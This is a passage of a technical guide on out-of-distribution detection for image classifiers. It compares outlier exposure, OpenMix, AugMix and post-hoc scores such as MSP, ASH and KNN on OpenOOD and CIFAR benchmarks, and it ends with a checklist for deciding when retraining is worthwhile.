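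Contamination may not fully explain why the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 51.4%. At OE's usual weight of 0.5, if a quarter of the outliers show known classes and are spread evenly over them, the ideal top probability on a familiar image falls only to about 89%, which would leave the predicted labels unchanged. Either the overlap was concentrated in a few classes or the training went wrong. Yang and colleagues note that OE was not tuned for this kind of data, and they trained each network only once.

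If accuracy drops sharply, a developer should check the outliers for known classes and try a lower weight on the outlier loss before concluding that outlier training doesn't work.

### Matching the score to the training

A post-hoc detector that works well on one network may fail on another. In OpenOOD v1.5, ASH is the best detector of far outliers on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark with a Swin-T transformer. ASH's average AUROC there is 45.4%, which is worse than guessing, while MSP reaches 82.5%.

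The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, which were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipe. The eight test sets ranged from near-OOD objects to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

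Average detection performance first rose with classification accuracy and then fell. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 above it.

That fall is very weak, so accuracy above the baseline barely predicts detection. The rise may have another cause, because most networks below the baseline had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to cause mistakes. Stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy and narrows the differences between logits, so the lower accuracy may not be what harms detection.

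The match between detector and network mattered more. The kind of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match accounted for another 21%. Some detectors did better or worse on a certain network than the averages for that detector and that network would predict. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD tests, the share due to the match rose to 33%.

The detectors most sensitive to the training recipe included ReAct and SCALE, which change the network's feature values according to their size. Some modern recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits, which removes the patterns these detectors use. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but its results were less predictable.

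Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistics of the features, such as KNN and GRAM, for networks with heavily modified training. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers, ranked second overall. But Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 61.7% for GRAM on near-OOD data with an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 76.0% for MSP. Half of the outlier categories in the 2026 study are digits, clothing and synthetic images, which may suit GRAM's focus on low-level patterns. Its high rank is therefore a poor reason to use it to detect new classes of familiar-looking objects.

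The near-OOD AUROCs for AugMix and RegMixup in OpenOOD v1.5 are a clear example of how the training recipe and the detection score interact. AugMix trains on mixtures of several distorted copies of each image, and RegMixup adds blends of two different images to the ordinary training data.

| Training | ImageNet-200: MSP | ImageNet-200: ASH | ImageNet-1K: MSP | ImageNet-1K: ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
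| Ordinary | 83.3 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 83.5 | 82.9 | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| RegMixup | 84.1 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

On ImageNet-200, RegMixup improves MSP but makes ASH three points worse. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix improves MSP by 1.5 points and ASH by 4. AugMix also raises ImageNet-1K accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and uses no outliers, so it is attractive for anyone who already plans to retrain.

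None of the 56 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study was trained for OOD detection, so the study does not test OE or rotation heads directly. But those methods deliberately change the logits and features, so there is little reason to expect the detection score that works best on the original network to remain the best after retraining.

A developer can sensibly start with the score that the loss trains, which is MSP or the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution for OE, and the energy for energy training. The next step is to try one distance-based detector, such as KNN, on both the original and the retrained network. If KNN on the original network matches OE with its own score, retraining has brought no gain in detection.

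### Mistakes on known classes

A classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images, and low confidence is often the only sign of them. MSP is quite good at finding these mistakes. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, a correct prediction had a higher MSP than a wrong one in 85% of comparisons. The figure was 63% for KNN and 50% for GRAM, which is no better than guessing.

This sensitivity has a downside for OOD detection. MSP separated outliers from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified images with only 68%. Flagging a misclassified dog is useful if every flagged input goes to a person, but it is a mistake if the system treats flagged inputs as new classes to learn.

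OE makes a network's confidence a less reliable sign of whether its prediction is wrong. *OpenMix* measured this effect on CIFAR, using 300,000 web images, with the known classes removed, as outliers. The table gives results for a Wide Residual Network trained on CIFAR-10. The first column is the share of wrong predictions that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of correct ones. The second is FPR95 for unfamiliar images, averaged over six test sets.

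| Training | Mistakes missed | FPR95, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 40.8 |
| OE | 38.8 | 3.5 |
| OpenMix | 22.1 | 16.9 |

The ordinary network mislabels about 410 of 10,000 familiar images, and checking its confidence misses 123 of those mistakes. If OE leaves accuracy unchanged, the number missed rises to about 159. OE made the same measure worse on all three architectures tested, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

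*OpenMix* attributes this to OE packing each class's features into a tighter region, which leaves more room for outliers but brings misclassified images closer to correctly classified ones. *OpenMix* instead blends each outlier with a known image and gives the blend a mixed label, for example 70% dog and 30% reject class. On a ResNet-110, this lowered the share of missed mistakes from 43% to 40%, whereas blending with a uniform target, as MixOE does, raised it to 62%.

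OpenMix is therefore the better choice when mistakes on known classes are common and harmful, and OE is much better when unfamiliar inputs are the main danger. OpenMix's advantage also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the share of missed mistakes only from 56.6% to 55.0%.

Post-hoc detectors can also be poor at finding mistakes. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the energy score missed 39% of the mistakes. But a post-hoc detector leaves the network unchanged, so a developer can use MSP to find mistakes and another score to find outliers. After OE, both scores come from the altered network.

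### Blurred and restyled images

A detector may also reject images of familiar classes because they look different from the training images. Full-spectrum tests measure this by adding such images to the in-distribution test set. In OpenOOD v1.5, these are corrupted photographs, artistic versions such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary ImageNet pictures. A good detector should accept all of them and still reject new classes.

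On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most methods. With MSP, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The best near-OOD result in this setting was 69.7%, from training with AugMix and scoring with SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class.

These figures count every rejected image of a known class as a mistake. That is too strict for many uses, because rejecting an image the classifier would have mislabelled may be helpful, and the classifier's accuracy also dropped from 76% to 54%.

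A developer can separate the two cases by setting the threshold on clean images, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them, then blurring or restyling another set of known images and counting the flags separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose the classifier labels 700 of 1,000 blurred images correctly, and the detector flags 90 of those and 210 of the other 300. The overall flag rate is 30%, but the detector flags only 13% of the images that the classifier labels correctly.

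The test should compare the same count, and the accuracy on the blurred images, before and after retraining. This is especially important for OE, because Li and colleagues found a drop in accuracy on such images.

### Repeating the training

Two networks trained identically can differ because their initial weights and the order of their training data are random. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD tests, OE's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points over three runs, so even its 1.5-point gain on ImageNet-200 is unlikely to be due to chance.

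On far outliers for CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for OE and 1.3 for LogitNorm, so the 0.1-point difference between their averages is too small to rank one above the other. OpenGAN varied much more, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points on far outliers for CIFAR-10.

Repeated runs with the same outliers measure the randomness of training, but not how much the result depends on which outliers the developer collected. The choice of outliers can have a far larger effect. Changing their source moved the average AUROC of Mohseni and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector by seven points. A developer with enough compute for six runs learns more from three runs with each of two outlier collections than from six with one.

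### Counting the alarms

AUROC does not show how many alarms someone will have to check. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. In the OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 9.5% after OE, with OOD as the positive class. On the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, the figures are 43.5% and 28.0%. If the threshold catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, the results are:

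| Unfamiliar inputs | Training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all test sets | Ordinary | 95 | 3,455 | 2.7% |
| Average of all test sets | OE | 95 | 940 | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-100 images | Ordinary | 95 | 4,307 | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 images | OE | 95 | 2,772 | 3.3% |

OE removes about 2,500 false alarms in the average case. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the total checking time falls from about 30 hours to 9. That may well justify an afternoon of retraining, although roughly nine out of ten alarms are still false.

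With a share $\pi$ of unfamiliar inputs and a false-alarm rate $r$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + r\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar ($\pi$ = 1%), the false-alarm rate $r$ must be just under 1% for half the alarms to be true. If 10% are unfamiliar, OE's rate of 9.5% is low enough, giving 950 true alarms and 855 false ones per 10,000 inputs.

In many systems, catching 95% of outliers would raise too many false alarms. A developer may instead set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary inputs, which gives 99 false alarms in this example. The developer then compares how many of the 100 unfamiliar inputs each network catches at that false-alarm rate. A retrained network with a better AUROC can still catch fewer, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones the system would never use.

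### Large pretrained models

Models pretrained on very large image collections offer another way to avoid outlier training. Examples include CLIP and DINOv2, the latter of which learned image features without labels. Both were trained on far more kinds of object than an ImageNet classifier is.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier, using the same type of transformer for all three. CLIP, which they gave only the class names, was much better on far outliers but had no clear advantage on near ones. They kept DINOv2's pretrained features fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. The resulting model beat the ordinary classifier in every detection test and was also more accurate.

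Later work confirms that pretrained features are strong. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 far outperform networks pretrained on ImageNet. In one of its fine-grained tests, KNN on DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 17%, compared with 30% for a CLIP-based method. DINOv2 still did poorly on some categories, possibly because they were rare in its pretraining data.

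CLIP can also use words in place of outlier images. The NegLabel detector compares each picture with the known class names and a long list of unrelated words. A picture that fits the unrelated words better is probably unfamiliar. *OODD* (2025) reports NegLabel AUROCs on ImageNet-1K of 99.5% for plants, 95.5% and 91.6% for two sets of scenes, and 90.2% for textures. MCM, which uses only the known class names, averages about three points lower across these sets.

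*OODD* adds a dictionary of features that the detector updates as test images arrive. The dictionary raised NegLabel's AUROC on textures to 94.5%, but it lowered MCM's AUROC on one set of scenes from 89.8% to 87.1%.

These results strengthen the case for skipping outlier training, but they don't show how much it would add to the same models, because none of the three papers compares a pretrained model trained with real outliers to one trained without them. The nearest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, whose artificial outliers improved CLIP much more with 100 ImageNet classes than with all 1,000. Outlier training may therefore still be useful for a narrow task, even when the model starts with broad knowledge.

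Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP a worse detector in the same experiment, so a developer who adapts a pretrained model should test the original features first. Otherwise, some of the improvement credited to outlier training may only be recovery from the damage done by fine-tuning.

Pretraining helps more with web photographs than with medical scans or factory images, so results from the standard tests are a weak guide for the latter two.

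### When to retrain

The first thing to try is the existing network with MSP and one or two other post-hoc scores, or a pretrained model with fixed features if the inputs are everyday photographs. If false alarms are already manageable, retraining is unnecessary.

Retraining with OE is worth trying when the developer can collect varied outliers free of known classes, and when the unfamiliar inputs are likely to resemble them in some way. The developer should keep the retrained network only if it passes these checks:

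- It beats the best post-hoc score on the original network by more than the variation between runs, using test outliers from a source unrelated to the training outliers.
- It does so for near and far outliers separately, if both may occur in use.
- Its accuracy on ordinary and altered images stays within a limit set beforehand.
- Its confidence still reveals mistakes on known classes, if the system relies on confidence for that purpose.
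- It reduces the number of alarms enough to matter at the expected share of unfamiliar inputs.

When no real outliers are available, LogitNorm is a reasonable first choice for a small classifier, as is a rotation head if the known objects have a clear upright position. The evidence for both methods is weaker with hundreds of classes, where post-hoc detectors do at least as well in most tests. At that scale, retraining with AugMix is easier to justify because it can improve both accuracy and detection.

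If a network fails only the check on altered images or the check on mistakes, the developer can lower the outlier weight and test again. If it fails the first check, the original network with a post-hoc score is the better detector and is easier to maintain.
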